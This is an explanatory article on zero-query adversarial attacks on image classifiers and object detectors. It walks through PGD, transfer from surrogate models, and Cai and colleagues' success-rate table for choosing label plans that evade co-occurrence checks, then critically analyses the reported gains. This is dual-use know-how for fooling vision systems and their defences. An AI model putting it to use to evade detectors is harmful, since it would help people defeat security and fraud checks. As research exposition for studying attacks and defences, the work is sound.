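# Zero-query adversarial attacks that choose a perturbation by its estimated success on a surrogate model

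## What does it mean to attack a model without querying it?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The change is called the perturbation, and the model under attack is called the victim. Most research concerns image classifiers, programs that take in a picture and return a label with a confidence score. Most attacks on classifiers need either the victim's internal parameters or its answers to test pictures. A zero-query attack uses neither. The attacker prepares the altered picture on their own equipment and sends it once.

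An attacker who cannot query the victim model beforehand can still try many perturbations on their own models, estimate which one would most likely work on the victim, and send only that one. Two research groups developed ways to make this estimate in 2022, and both built on the same basic tools.

### The panda and the perturbation budget

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy gave a classifier a photograph of a panda, which it labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then added a faint pattern, which the classifier labelled "nematode" with 8.2% confidence when given the pattern alone. The altered photograph still looks like the same panda to a person, but the classifier labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

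Attackers usually keep a perturbation inconspicuous by limiting how much any pixel value can change. This limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε. An ordinary image file stores the brightness of each pixel in each colour as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8 allows a value of 120 to become anything from 112 to 128. The panda's perturbation was smaller than one step on that scale. KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* explains that it does not alter the 8-bit version of the picture, so saving the photograph as an ordinary file would erase it. An attacker who has to deliver a file therefore needs a larger budget. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) allows 16, and *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* (Cai, Rane and colleagues, 2022) allows between 10 and 50. A change of 50 is about a fifth of the whole range and is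 hard to call imperceptible.

Such small changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If every value moves a little in the direction that hurts the classifier, the effects add up. Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that this sum grows with the number of values, while the change to each stays tiny. Random noise of the same size mostly fails because its effects cancel out.

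The panda attack was untargeted. It altered the picture to make the model stop labeling it "panda", without choosing "gibbon" in advance. A targeted attack would have aimed for "gibbon" from the start and counted every other label as a failure.

### Projected gradient descent

Goodfellow and his co-authors had white-box access, meaning they could use the classifier's parameters. This let them compute a gradient, which shows whether a small increase in each pixel value would raise or lower the model's loss (a number measuring how wrong its answer is). Their fast gradient sign method takes a single step, changing every pixel value by the maximum allowed amount in the direction that raises the loss.

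Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for it as the strongest attack that relies on gradients alone, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark attack. The update is

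xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y) ) )

Here xₜ is the picture after t steps, f(xₜ) is the model's output for it, y is the true label ("panda"), L is the loss and ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the pixel values. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient value, and α is the step size. Finally, the projection Π moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value.

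For example, one pixel value in the panda's ear might start at 120, with a budget of 8 and a step size of 2. If the gradient there is positive, the first step raises the value to 122. The attacker then runs the altered picture through the model and computes a new gradient, because the old one no longer applies. If the gradient stays positive, the value reaches 128 after four steps. A fifth step would take it to 130, but the projection returns it to 128. If the gradient turns negative, the next step lowers the value. The attacker updates all 150,528 values at the same time and stops after a set number of steps.

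The targeted version replaces the label y with "gibbon" and changes the plus sign in front of α to a minus, so that each step lowers the loss for "gibbon". Cai and colleagues use this version with a step size of 2 and at most 50 steps, and their projection also keeps every value between 0 and 255.

Cai and colleagues start from the unaltered picture. Mądry and colleagues instead start each run at a random point within the budget, so every run ends in a different perturbation. They restarted PGD 100,000 times on single images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, two collections of small pictures. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, but the perturbations were about as far apart as random points would be, at angles close to 90 degrees. An attacker with a single attempt can therefore produce as many altered panda pictures as they like, but all of them will have about the same loss,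 so the attacker has to choose among them on some other basis.

### Surrogates and transfer

An attacker with only black-box access does not have the victim's parameters, so they cannot compute its gradient. Instead, they usually run PGD on a surrogate, a model they do have and use in the victim's place, and hope that the perturbation transfers, meaning that it also succeeds against the victim. Perturbations often do transfer. By 2014, Szegedy and others had noticed that classifiers with different designs or training data tend to fail on the same adversarial examples.

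How often an attack transfers depends heavily on the pair of models. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran a ten-step attack, in effect PGD without the random start, on 1,000 images with a budget of 16. Their surrogate was ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. The altered images fooled ResNet-50 99.6% of the time. They fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, 36.5% of the time, and a vision transformer, which has a quite different design, 7.5% of the time. Success on ResNet-50 alone would therefore be a poor estimate of success on the transformer.

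The one-step method fooled ResNet-50 in only 49.2% of cases, but it did better than the ten-step attack on both of the other models, fooling VGG-16 in 54.6% of cases and the transformer in 11.9%. Extra steps can fit a perturbation to peculiarities of the surrogate that the victim does not share. Success on the surrogate is therefore a poor predictor of success on other models. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) notes more generally that transfer attacks, however well they do on average, are not guaranteed to work against a given victim.

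### From thousands of answers to none

Some black-box attackers don't need to rely on transfer because they can query the victim, which means sending it an input and observing the result. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks in *SoK* and sorted them by whether the attacker can query the victim before sending the final input, and by how much information each query returns.

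The most informative victim models return a confidence score for every label. An attacker who alters a patch of the photograph and sees "panda" fall from 57.7% to 55% knows that the change helped, keeps it and tries another. Many commercial services return scores for only the few most likely labels. Others return only a label or, for some face-recognition systems, only "match" or "no match", so the attacker can't tell how close a failed attempt came to succeeding.

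Korgialas, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR++*, put the usual number of queries for attacks guided by the victim's responses at hundreds to thousands, but the range is wide. Suya and colleagues mention untargeted attacks that often succeed with fewer than 100 queries when the victim returns every score. In a targeted experiment of their own, where the attacker saw only the top label's score, they set the limit at 100,000. Cai and colleagues use a few-query attacker for comparison, who learns only whether an attempt worked and may adjust and retry up to five times.

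In the most restrictive setting, the attacker gets no feedback from the target. Under the current definition, given by Awad and colleagues, the attacker "issues zero queries to the target during attack generation". Korgialas and colleagues, who attack deepfake detectors, also forbid queries while the attacker chooses among finished candidates. The extra condition is there because an earlier system called ARMOR could include the victim's output in the score it used to mix perturbations. Someone who makes twenty altered panda images on a surrogate and then checks which of them work on the victim has made up to twenty queries, even if the victim wasn't used to make the images.

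An attacker who cannot query a model may still have useful knowledge. In *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026), the attacker cannot query the victim and knows neither its design nor its parameters, but has labelled public data on which to train a surrogate. Suya and colleagues treat such data as a separate dimension of the threat model. They found that most no-query attacks assume a surrogate whose training data closely match the victim's. They consider it more realistic for the attacker to have plenty of data that only partly resemble the victim's, but they found no attack designed for that situation.

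### Why an attacker may get only one attempt

Some attackers never learn whether their attack succeeded. Suya and colleagues give the example of a malware author whose file has to pass a scanner at another organisation, and who never sees the scanner's verdict. Cai and colleagues add that even when an attacker can query the victim model, someone may be monitoring the attacker's communications, so the queries would reveal the attack.

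Other attackers see the result of their attack but get only one attempt. *Ranking the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Levy, Amit and colleagues, 2022) describes a person trying to fool an airport's face-recognition system or a bank's fraud detector. If the attempt fails, the system may lock them out or tighten its checks.

These two handicaps are different. The malware author gets no feedback but could perhaps send a thousand variants and hope that one gets through. The traveller at the airport gets feedback immediately, but too late to use it. Both have to decide what to send before learning anything from the victim, and a strict zero-query attack imposes both handicaps. The airport and the bank are motivating examples. Both research groups ran their experiments on public image collections, where a failed attempt doesn't lock the attacker out, so the results are evidence about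 whether a single attempt succeeds, but not about the consequences of failure.

### Making, estimating and sending

In a zero-query attack that includes a rehearsal, the attacker makes candidates, estimates on surrogates which one is best, and sends it. For the panda, the attacker might run PGD twenty times from random starts on one surrogate, test the twenty results on several other models they have, and send the image that fools the most of those models.

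Korgialas and colleagues generate, select and submit the image in separate stages. They first build an archive of altered versions of a fake face, using five perturbation methods and mixtures of their outputs. The system discards any version that exceeds the perturbation budget or looks too different from the original. From the rest, it picks the version that three surrogate detectors, on average, most confidently label "real". It sends only that version to the victim model and does not use the victim's answer to revise it.

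Most research has gone into the first stage. Wang and colleagues collected more than a hundred transfer attacks and sorted them into six families. Some smooth the gradient from step to step, some resize or otherwise transform the image before computing the gradient, and some replace the loss function. Others modify the surrogate's internals, attack several surrogates together, or train a separate network to produce perturbations. In their tests, one gradient-smoothing method, GRA, fooled the vision transformer 46.3% of the time, against 7.5% for the plain ten-step attack. *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Gao, 2026) presents an attack that computes a better starting point for the perturbation and adjusts the surrogate's parameters as it runs.

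All of these methods raise the average success rate, but an attacker can't use an average to decide which picture to send. Even with GRA, more than half of the pictures failed against the transformer. Suppose that five of the twenty altered pandas would fool the victim. An attacker who picks at random has a one in four chance of success, and a worthless estimate would not improve on that. With a perfect estimate, the attacker would always succeed, using the same twenty pictures. A better first-stage method might turn the five into nine, which would raise the chance for a random pick to nine in twenty. If all twenty would work, or none, the choice makes no difference, so an estimate is most useful when some candidates would work and others would fail.

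Researchers have studied selection much less. Levy and colleagues knew of no earlier method for ranking adversarial examples by how likely they are to transfer, and in 2023 Suya and colleagues were still calling for better criteria for choosing candidates.

Attackers also differ in what they can choose. Levy and colleagues distinguish an attacker who can use any of several inputs, such as a malware author with many programs to disguise, from one who must alter a particular input, such as one patient's medical scan. The first could search a hundred panda photographs for the easiest to disguise, while the second can only compare perturbations of a single photograph. In both cases, Levy and colleagues score the perturbed pictures by expected transferability, the probability that a picture fools a model drawn at random from the possible victim models.

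The attacker can also estimate success before generating any perturbed image. Cai and colleagues attack photographs that contain several objects, so they first have to choose a target label for each object. They choose using a precomputed table of how often objects with one label can be changed to another on the surrogate, then run PGD.

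## How does a table of surrogate success rates pick an attack plan?

Cai and colleagues attack object detectors, programs that find several objects in one picture and give each a box, a label and a confidence score. For a photograph of a living room, a detector might list a sofa, a cat and a television. An attacker who wants the sofa labeled a boat could aim targeted PGD at the sofa alone. The detector would then report a boat, a cat and a television, and a defender can set up the system to flag such an unlikely combination.

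### The defence: objects that don't belong together

In *Connecting the Dots*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020) built such a defence from auto-encoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, training one for each class of object. The boat network learned from boats in their usual surroundings, so it should reproduce a boat in a living room badly, and a large error signals an attack. In most of their tests, a randomly chosen attacked picture scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one over 95% of the time.

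Those auto-encoders depend on the internal layers of one widely used detector, Faster R-CNN. Yin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes*, use only the detector's output, so their method works with any detector. They turn the list of detected objects into a sentence, with one word for each object's label and rough position. Then they hide a word and have a language model trained on ordinary scenes predict it. If the predictions don't match the detections, the picture is suspect. The method is somewhat less accurate, scoring over 72% on the same measure in most cases.

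Cai, Xie and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* that both defences were tested against attacks that ignored context. An attacker who knows about the check would be harder to catch, because they could also change the cat and the television so that the whole list looks normal.

In 2022, Cai and colleagues set out to evade a simpler check, which rejects a list of labels if any two of them never occur together in the training photographs.

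### Counting which labels occur together

The check starts from an N × N co-occurrence matrix, G, where N is the number of labels. The entry G(i, j) counts the pairs of objects with labels i and j that appear together in the training photographs. Dividing each entry by its row total gives a second matrix, whose entries Cai and colleagues treat as the probability of seeing label j when label i is present.

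Unlike G, the second matrix is not symmetric. Cai and colleagues print it for Pascal VOC, a photo dataset with 20 kinds of object. "Person" makes up 72% of the bicycle row, while "bicycle" makes up only 6% of the person row, because people appear with many other objects.

The same counts define a context graph. Each label is a node, and an edge joins two labels that have appeared together. A list of objects is context-consistent if its labels form a fully connected subgraph, meaning that every two of them share an edge.

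A defender can require more than one shared appearance by setting a threshold, η, and keeping only the edges whose count is above it. When η is zero, every training photograph is guaranteed to pass. A higher threshold leaves the attacker fewer labels to choose from but also rejects genuine photographs of unusual combinations.

The check covers labels only in pairs, so three labels can pass even if no photograph contained all three, as long as each pair has appeared together in some photograph.

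In the VOC matrix, sofas, cats and televisions all occur with one another, so the original living room passes the check. Boats occur with cats and with televisions 0% of the time, so the check detects an attack that changes only the sofa to a boat.

In one published example, the attacker wanted a chair to pass for a dog. A plan with random labels turned the chair into a dog but turned two other chairs into a bus and a bird, and the check rejected the resulting list of labels. A context-consistent plan produced two dogs and a person, which passed.

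### What the table of success rates contains

Several context-consistent plans are usually available, and some label changes are easier to make than others. Cai and colleagues record how easy each change is in a perturbation success probability matrix (PSPM). Each entry M(i, j) is the probability that the attack can change an object's label from i to j.

To fill in the entry for cat and bird, an attacker takes cat photographs from the training set, runs the attack on each with "bird" as the target, and records how often the surrogate classifies the result as a bird. If 30 of 50 attempts work, the entry is 0.60. The entry for bird and cat needs its own experiment, because making the surrogate classify birds as cats may be harder or easier.

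Every entry depends on the surrogate (or group of surrogates), the perturbation budget and the attack algorithm, and all three appear as subscripts in the full notation. Cai and colleagues' table is for Faster R-CNN, a budget of 10 and PGD, so it would not describe a budget of 50 or a different detector.

The table also has the same entry for every cat, whether it is large and well lit or half hidden, although Cai and colleagues name pose, size and lighting as reasons why some changes succeed more often than others. Levy and colleagues avoid this by scoring each finished image separately.

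The success rates come from the surrogate, so Cai and colleagues call plans based on them "at best, approximations" when the victim is a different model. They hypothesized only that such a plan would do better than one chosen at random from the consistent plans.

### Algorithm 1, step by step

The procedure that combines the two matrices appears in the paper as Algorithm 1. It takes the list of objects in the scene and one required change, such as sofa to boat. It then does the following:

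1. Put the target label, "boat", into the plan for the sofa.
2. Collect the permitted labels, meaning all those whose count with "boat" in G is above η.
3. For each remaining object, look along its row of the PSPM and choose the permitted label with the highest success rate.

Suppose the only available labels are bird, boat, bus and person. All four are permitted, since each occurs with boats in the VOC photographs (two boats often appear together). The success rates below are invented.

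| Original object | to bird | to boat | to bus | to person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Television | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The cat's highest entry is 0.60, for "bird", and the television's is 0.90, for "bus". The plan is therefore to have the sofa misclassified as "boat", the cat as "bird" and the television as "bus". PGD then computes a single perturbation for the whole picture that targets all three labels.

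Cai and colleagues make one exception, for any object that overlaps heavily with the sofa, meaning that the area the two boxes share is at least 30% of the area they cover together. That object also gets the label "boat". They found that any other label made the main change less likely to work.

An object can also keep its own label if that label is permitted. In another published example, the attacker changed a sofa's label to bicycle and a chair's to person but kept a television's label, because televisions and bicycles occur together.

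Algorithm 1 never uses the success rate for changing sofa to boat, because the attacker has already fixed that change and it is the same in every plan. The algorithm uses the table only to choose labels for the surrounding objects. Good labels help the list pass the check. They may also help make the detector label the sofa as a boat, because detectors use the rest of the picture when they label an object.

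The earlier attack by Cai and colleagues gives some evidence for this second effect, because its victims ran no context check and success meant only that the main object took the target label. With a budget of 10 on VOC photographs, the attack fooled the RetinaNet detector 13.8% of the time when it changed only the main object, 19.4% when it also gave other objects random labels, and 22.6% when it chose those labels by co-occurrence. The attacker could retry after a failure in the last two cases, so the effect of sensible labels is the difference between them, about three percentage points.

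### Three ways to choose the best plan

Cai and colleagues list three rules for choosing among consistent plans: maximise each entry separately, maximise the average entry, or maximise the smallest entry. They use the first rule "for simplicity", and Algorithm 1 implements it.

If the attacker can choose each object's label freely from the permitted set, the simple rule costs nothing. Write b*ₖ for the label with the highest success rate for object k. For any other choice bₖ,

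M(aₖ, bₖ) ≤ M(aₖ, b*ₖ) for every k

where aₖ is the object's original label. No entry in another plan can exceed the matching entry in this one, so no other plan can have a higher average or a higher minimum. (Another plan can tie on the minimum.) In the living room, the plan with bird and bus has entries of 0.60 and 0.90, and it wins under all three rules.

The rules can disagree only when the choice for one object limits the choice for another, and the context check creates such a limit. Birds and buses each occur with boats, but their co-occurrence with each other in the VOC matrix is 0%. So even if the attack makes the detector report a boat, a bird and a bus as intended, the check rejects the list.

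Algorithm 1 as printed does not prevent this. It compares each new label with the target label but not with the other new labels, although the definition of consistency requires an edge between every pair. Cai and colleagues describe their plans as consistent "by construction", which would be true only if their code includes a comparison missing from the printed steps.

Once the attacker rules out the combination of bird and bus, no remaining plan has the highest entry for both objects, so the separate rule has no solution. The other two rules choose different plans:

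| Plan | Cat's entry | Television's entry | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat to person, television to bus | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Cat to bird, television to person | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

The average rule selects the plan with the bus (0.60 against 0.55), because one very easy change makes up for a hard one. The minimum rule selects the plan with the bird (0.50 against 0.30). If the two changes succeeded or failed independently, both would work 27% of the time in the plan with the bus (0.30 × 0.90) and 30% of the time in the plan with the bird (0.60 × 0.50). The minimum rule selects the better plan in this example, but the average rule could do so with other numbers.

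Including the sofa's own entry adds the same amount to every plan's average, so the ranking by average stays the same. But it can make plans tie under the minimum rule. If sofa to boat had a success rate of only 0.20, both plans would have a minimum of 0.20.

The missing comparison matters most when the target label occurs with almost every other label. "Person" occurs with all 19 other VOC labels, so Algorithm 1 excludes nothing when "person" is the target and η is zero. Of the 171 pairs those 19 labels form, 102 show 0% in both directions in the published matrix, a count the paper does not report. The percentages are rounded, so some of these pairs may be rare rather than absent. For example, the person row shows 0% for aeroplanes, although people make up 28% of the aeroplane row.

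The shortcut dates from the 2021 attack. Cai and colleagues drew each extra object's label at random, in proportion to how often that label occurs with the target, and treated the draws as independent. They explained that modelling all the labels jointly would take a lot of data. The 2022 check needs only the pairwise counts that the attacker already has.

An attacker could close the gap by listing every combination of labels, discarding those with a missing edge and ranking the rest. The test photographs contain at most six objects, so the attacker has at most five labels to choose. With 20 options for each label, there are at most 3.2 million combinations, which a computer can search quickly.

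### Do the attackers need the table?

A much simpler way to pass the check is to change every object's label to "boat". Every VOC label occurs with itself in the training photographs, so a list of three boats is always consistent at a threshold of zero.

*GLOW* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested giving every object the target label on photographs from COCO, a larger collection with 80 labels, using a budget of 30 and no queries. This plan succeeded 21%, 34% and 38% of the time when the target label suited the scene badly, moderately and well, compared with 18%, 29% and 34% for the 2021 attack by Cai and colleagues. Neither paper shows whether the PSPM beats this simple plan, because *GLOW* did not test the PSPM and Cai and colleagues did not test the plan.

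Bao and colleagues concluded that a co-occurrence check is too easy to fool, and designed an attack that also considers the positions and sizes of objects. It searches the training photographs that contain a boat for the one whose layout best matches the living room, then gives each object in the living room the label of its match. Since all the labels come from one real photograph, every pair of labels has occurred together, which avoids the gap in Algorithm 1.

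Bao and colleagues choose the most plausible scene without considering how hard each change is. The best-matching photograph might require turning a television into a bird, which works only 5% of the time in the invented table. Cai and colleagues instead choose the easiest changes that the check allows. An attacker could in principle score plans on both plausibility and ease.

No method that Bao and colleagues tested on COCO without queries, including their own, succeeded more than 4% of the time when the detected layout also had to resemble that of a real photograph.

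### What the table costs

The context graph takes little work to build, because the attacker only has to count labels in an existing labelled dataset. The PSPM needs an experiment for every ordered pair of different labels. With N labels, that is N(N − 1) experiments, or 380 for the 20 labels of VOC and 6,320 for the 80 labels of COCO.

The attacker also needs a separate table for each surrogate and each budget. Cai and colleagues use five budgets, so one surrogate requires 1,900 entries on VOC and 31,600 on COCO. Changing the attack algorithm means rebuilding every table. Cai and colleagues list the work of building these tables among the method's limitations.

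Estimating each entry takes many runs of the attack. If an attacker tried 50 objects per pair, with 50 steps of PGD each, the table would take 950,000 gradient computations for VOC and 15.8 million for COCO. The entries would still be rough, because an estimate from 50 objects has a standard error of about 0.07 when the true success rate is 0.50. The table could easily rank a label with a true rate of 0.50 above one with 0.55. Halving the standard error would take four times as many runs.

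The attacker does all of this work in advance on their own equipment. Once the table exists, planning an attack on a new photograph takes only a few look-ups, and the attacker can reuse the table as long as the surrogate, budget and algorithm stay the same.

### What the attacker has to know about the victim

Cai and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the kind of data the victim system handles, and that the surrogate and victim share the same model of context. They add that this rarely holds in practice, where the two sides may have different data, partly overlapping label sets, and similar but not identical context graphs.

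The researchers did not test what happens when the assumptions fail. All four detectors were trained on the same COCO photographs, and for the VOC tests the researchers restricted all four to the same 20 labels. Suya and colleagues found this close match between surrogate and victim in most no-query attacks and considered it unrealistic.

Some evidence suggests that context graphs vary little between collections of everyday photographs. In the 2021 paper, Cai and colleagues compared the co-occurrence matrices of VOC and COCO for their 20 shared labels and found an average correlation of 0.90 between matching rows. They concluded that an attacker could use either graph in place of the other. However, a correlation depends mostly on the large entries, such as the high values for "person" in both matrices, while the check depends on which entries are zero. Two matrices can therefore correlate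 strongly but differ on many rare pairs, and any of these differences could make the victim reject a list that the attacker believed was safe.

The victim may also use a different kind of context. Cai and colleagues note that co-occurrence leaves out the size and position of objects and their relation to the background. Their attack can relabel the sofa, the cat and the television, but the picture still shows a living room. *ContextShift* (2026) placed objects against more and less fitting backgrounds, and detectors of several designs missed more objects as the fit got worse. So a detector may not report the boat at all. Cai and colleagues also saw objects disappear from the list, especially at small budgets, though they attributed this to the perturbation rather than the background.

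*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a newer defence that checks whether two models agree about the same picture, instead of whether the labels fit together. One model is an object detector, and the other is a segmentation model that outlines each object. The defence measures how often the two agree on an object's place and label. A perturbation made for the detector alone lowers the agreement sharply. An attack that makes the detector report a boat, a bird and a person would be no harder to catch than one that makes it report a boat, a cat and a television, because the segmentation model could still find a sofa where the detector reports a boat. The attacker would have to fool both models in the same way, and a PSPM measured on detectors doesn't show how often that works.

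## How much does the surrogate's estimate add to the attack?

To test whether the PSPM improves an attack, Cai and colleagues compared several ways of choosing labels. They used 500 test photographs from VOC and 500 from COCO, each with two to six objects, and budgets of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. In each experiment, one of four detectors (Faster R-CNN, Libra R-CNN, RetinaNet and FoveaBox) served as the surrogate and the other three as black-box victims.

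Three of the attacks got one attempt at each photograph and no feedback. They differed only in how they chose labels for the objects around the main one. The first chose them at random, so its plans were consistent only by chance. ZQA chose at random from the labels that occur with the target label, and ZQA-PSPM used Algorithm 1.

The fooling rate is the percentage of attempts in which the main object took the target label and the full list of detected objects passed the context check. The difference in fooling rate between random labels and ZQA shows how much consistency adds, and the difference between ZQA and ZQA-PSPM shows how much the surrogate's estimate adds.

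### Splitting the gain

With Faster R-CNN as the surrogate and a budget of 50, the fooling rates on VOC were:

| Victim | Random labels | ZQA | ZQA-PSPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 29.0% | 46.6% | 51.2% |
| Libra R-CNN | 30.0% | 52.2% | 61.6% |
| FoveaBox | 25.4% | 54.0% | 56.8% |

Consistency added between 17.6 and 28.6 percentage points, and the PSPM added between 2.8 and 9.4.

In this experiment, the PSPM helped most at a budget of 50, where its gain averaged 5.6 points across the three victims, compared with 1.7 to 3.3 points at the smaller budgets. Against Libra R-CNN, the gain was 9.4 points at a budget of 50 and 0.4 at 40, then 0.2, 1.0 and 3.6 as the budget fell to 10. It is hard to see why the PSPM would help so much at 50 and hardly at all at 40, so chance probably accounts for part of the 9.4.

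Each row below averages 15 black-box results, across all five budgets and all three victims, so it is steadier than single results. Cai and colleagues did not publish these averages, which are calculated from their tables.

| Photographs and surrogate | Random labels | ZQA | ZQA-PSPM | Gain from consistency | Gain from PSPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, Faster R-CNN | 25.8% | 44.9% | 47.9% | 19.1 points | 3.1 points |
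| VOC, Libra R-CNN | 21.1% | 35.1% | 37.2% | 14.0 points | 2.1 points |
| COCO, Faster R-CNN | 23.8% | 30.6% | 33.1% | 6.8 points | 2.5 points |

In the first row, the PSPM accounts for about a seventh of the total improvement over random labels. An attacker who used it would get roughly one extra success in every 32 attempts, but would have to run the 380 experiments that a VOC table requires for each budget.

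Raising ZQA's budget above 30 added little in the first row's experiment. The average rate was 23% at a budget of 10, 47% at 20, and between 51% and 52% from 30 to 50.

### Why consistency matters so much

The results on the surrogate suggest that consistent labels help mainly by getting the list past the check, rather than by making the detector accept the main object's new label. At a budget of 50 on VOC, ZQA succeeded against Faster R-CNN 90.0% of the time, so PGD usually produced its target labels. With random labels and the same budget, the rate was 34.0%, and many of the resulting lists contained pairs that the check rejects.

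The 2021 attack by Cai and colleagues faced no check. Choosing its extra labels by context instead of at random added 4.3 points on VOC and 3.2 on COCO, averaged over six black-box victims and three budgets (again calculated from the published table). A gain on VOC of about 4 points without a check, compared with 14 to 19 with one, also suggests that most of the larger gain comes from passing the check. The comparison is rough, since Cai and colleagues used two surrogates and could retry.

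This would also explain why consistency added less on COCO. Against the surrogate at a budget of 50, random labels succeeded 55.2% of the time on COCO and 34.0% on VOC, even though ZQA did worse on COCO (82.2% against 90.0%). The check must have accepted more of the random lists on COCO, because COCO has far more training photographs in which a pair of labels could appear together.

In an independent zero-query experiment that included a co-occurrence check, Bao and colleagues compared the context-based labels of the 2021 attack with random labels. Averaged over their three kinds of target label, the context-based labels raised the fooling rate from 20% to 27% on COCO, close to the gain that Cai and colleagues found there, but only from about 18% to 19% on VOC. Bao and colleagues used different victim models and drew labels differently. They also appear to have taken their context from COCO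 photographs in both tests, which would make the check on VOC more lenient. Whatever the reason for the smaller gain, the 19-point gain is specific to one version of the check and is not a general estimate of how much consistency adds.

### How precise are the PSPM results?

A fooling rate from 500 photographs has some random error. If the true rate is p and the photographs are independent, the standard error is

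√( p(1 − p) / 500 )

which is about 2.2 points when p is 50%. For the difference between two rates measured on separate sets of photographs, the standard error would be about 3.2 points, and a gain would have to exceed about 6.2 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Only one of the 45 PSPM gains behind the table of averages, the 9.4, is that large.

That test is too strict, because ZQA and ZQA-PSPM attacked the same photographs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains that comparing results item by item removes the part of the error that comes from some items being easier than others. The comparison then depends on how often only one of the two attacks works. Suppose ZQA-PSPM succeeds on 55 photographs where ZQA fails, and fails on 40 where ZQA succeeds. The gain is 15 photographs, or 3 points, with a standard error of about 1.9 points.

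Cai and colleagues do not report these counts, so readers cannot calculate the paired error from the published tables. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) gives a rule of thumb that the standard error of a paired difference is often about the same as that of a single rate. The rule comes from tests of language models and may not fit object detectors. If it does, the error here is about 2.2 points, and a gain near the 50% mark needs to reach about 4.4 points, or two standard errors. Six of the 45 gains are that large.

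The case for the PSPM therefore rests on many small gains. It improves the attack in all 30 comparisons on VOC and in 13 of the 15 on COCO. If the PSPM made no difference and each VOC result were an independent coin toss, the chance of 30 gains out of 30 would be about one in a billion.

But the results are far from independent, because they reuse the same photographs across budgets and victims. A zero-query perturbation doesn't depend on the victim, so the same altered picture can also serve for all three. If ZQA happened to draw poor labels for some photographs, its rate would drop against every victim at once, and the PSPM would look better in several columns of the table. Cai and colleagues report one rate for each combination, without repeated draws or error bars.

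The 15 gains in the first row average 3.1 points, but they are related, so the standard error of that average lies between two extremes that Miller describes. If the gains were fully independent, the standard error would be about 0.6 points, and the average would be more than five standard errors above zero. If they were perfectly correlated, they would count as a single result with a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the average would be only 1.4 standard errors above zero.

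The average gain from consistency in the same row is more than six standard errors above zero, even if all 15 results are treated as a single result and the pairing is ignored. The PSPM probably helps too, since its average gain was similar with both surrogates and on both sets of photographs. The data are too coarse to distinguish a true gain of one point from one of four, or to show which victims or budgets benefit most.

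### Do the success rates themselves explain the gain?

Even if the gain is real, it may not come entirely from better estimates. Algorithm 1 differs from ZQA in two other ways.

It looks up the same row of the PSPM for every chair in a photograph, so three chairs get the same new label unless one overlaps the main object. ZQA draws a label for each chair separately and may turn them into a dog, a bus and a person. A list with fewer distinct labels contains fewer pairs that the check could reject.

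Algorithm 1 also keeps an object's original label whenever that label is the best permitted choice. PGD then only has to preserve a label the detector already outputs, which is presumably easier than producing a new one. ZQA keeps an original label only when it draws that label by chance.

An attacker could copy both features without measuring any success rates, by keeping every permitted label and giving one new label to all remaining objects of the same kind. Cai and colleagues did not test this plan. Comparing it with ZQA-PSPM would have isolated the value of the estimates.

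They also did not try every consistent plan on each photograph to see how often at least one would have worked. Without that figure, a gain of 3 points is hard to judge. If at least one plan would have fooled the victim on 50% of the photographs, the PSPM captured most of the possible improvement, but if the figure is 80%, it captured very little.

### Which detectors the results cover

All four detectors are convolutional networks. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* reports that attacks transfer mainly between models with similar backbones (the part of a detector that extracts visual features). *Corrupting Attention* (2026) found that most attacks designed for convolutional detectors transfer poorly to transformer-based ones.

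Cai and colleagues' earlier results are less clear-cut. They tested the 2021 attack on six black-box victims, including two transformer detectors. At a budget of 20 on VOC, DETR was the hardest to fool, at 34.0%, and Deformable DETR was the easiest, at 58.4%. Consistent labels beat random ones by about six points on both transformer detectors. Nobody has published a test of the PSPM against either detector.

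### The JPEG test

Saving a picture as a JPEG discards fine detail, and a small perturbation consists largely of fine detail. A defender can therefore compress every incoming picture before passing it to the detector. Cai and colleagues repeated the VOC experiment with Faster R-CNN as the surrogate and JPEG compression at quality 95, and concluded that their attack was resilient.

ZQA-PSPM's average black-box rate, calculated from the published tables, fell from 47.9% to 40.6%. At a budget of 10, it fell by about a third, from 26.3% to 17.4%. The PSPM's gain over ZQA shrank to an average of 1.6 points but stayed positive in 14 of the 15 results.

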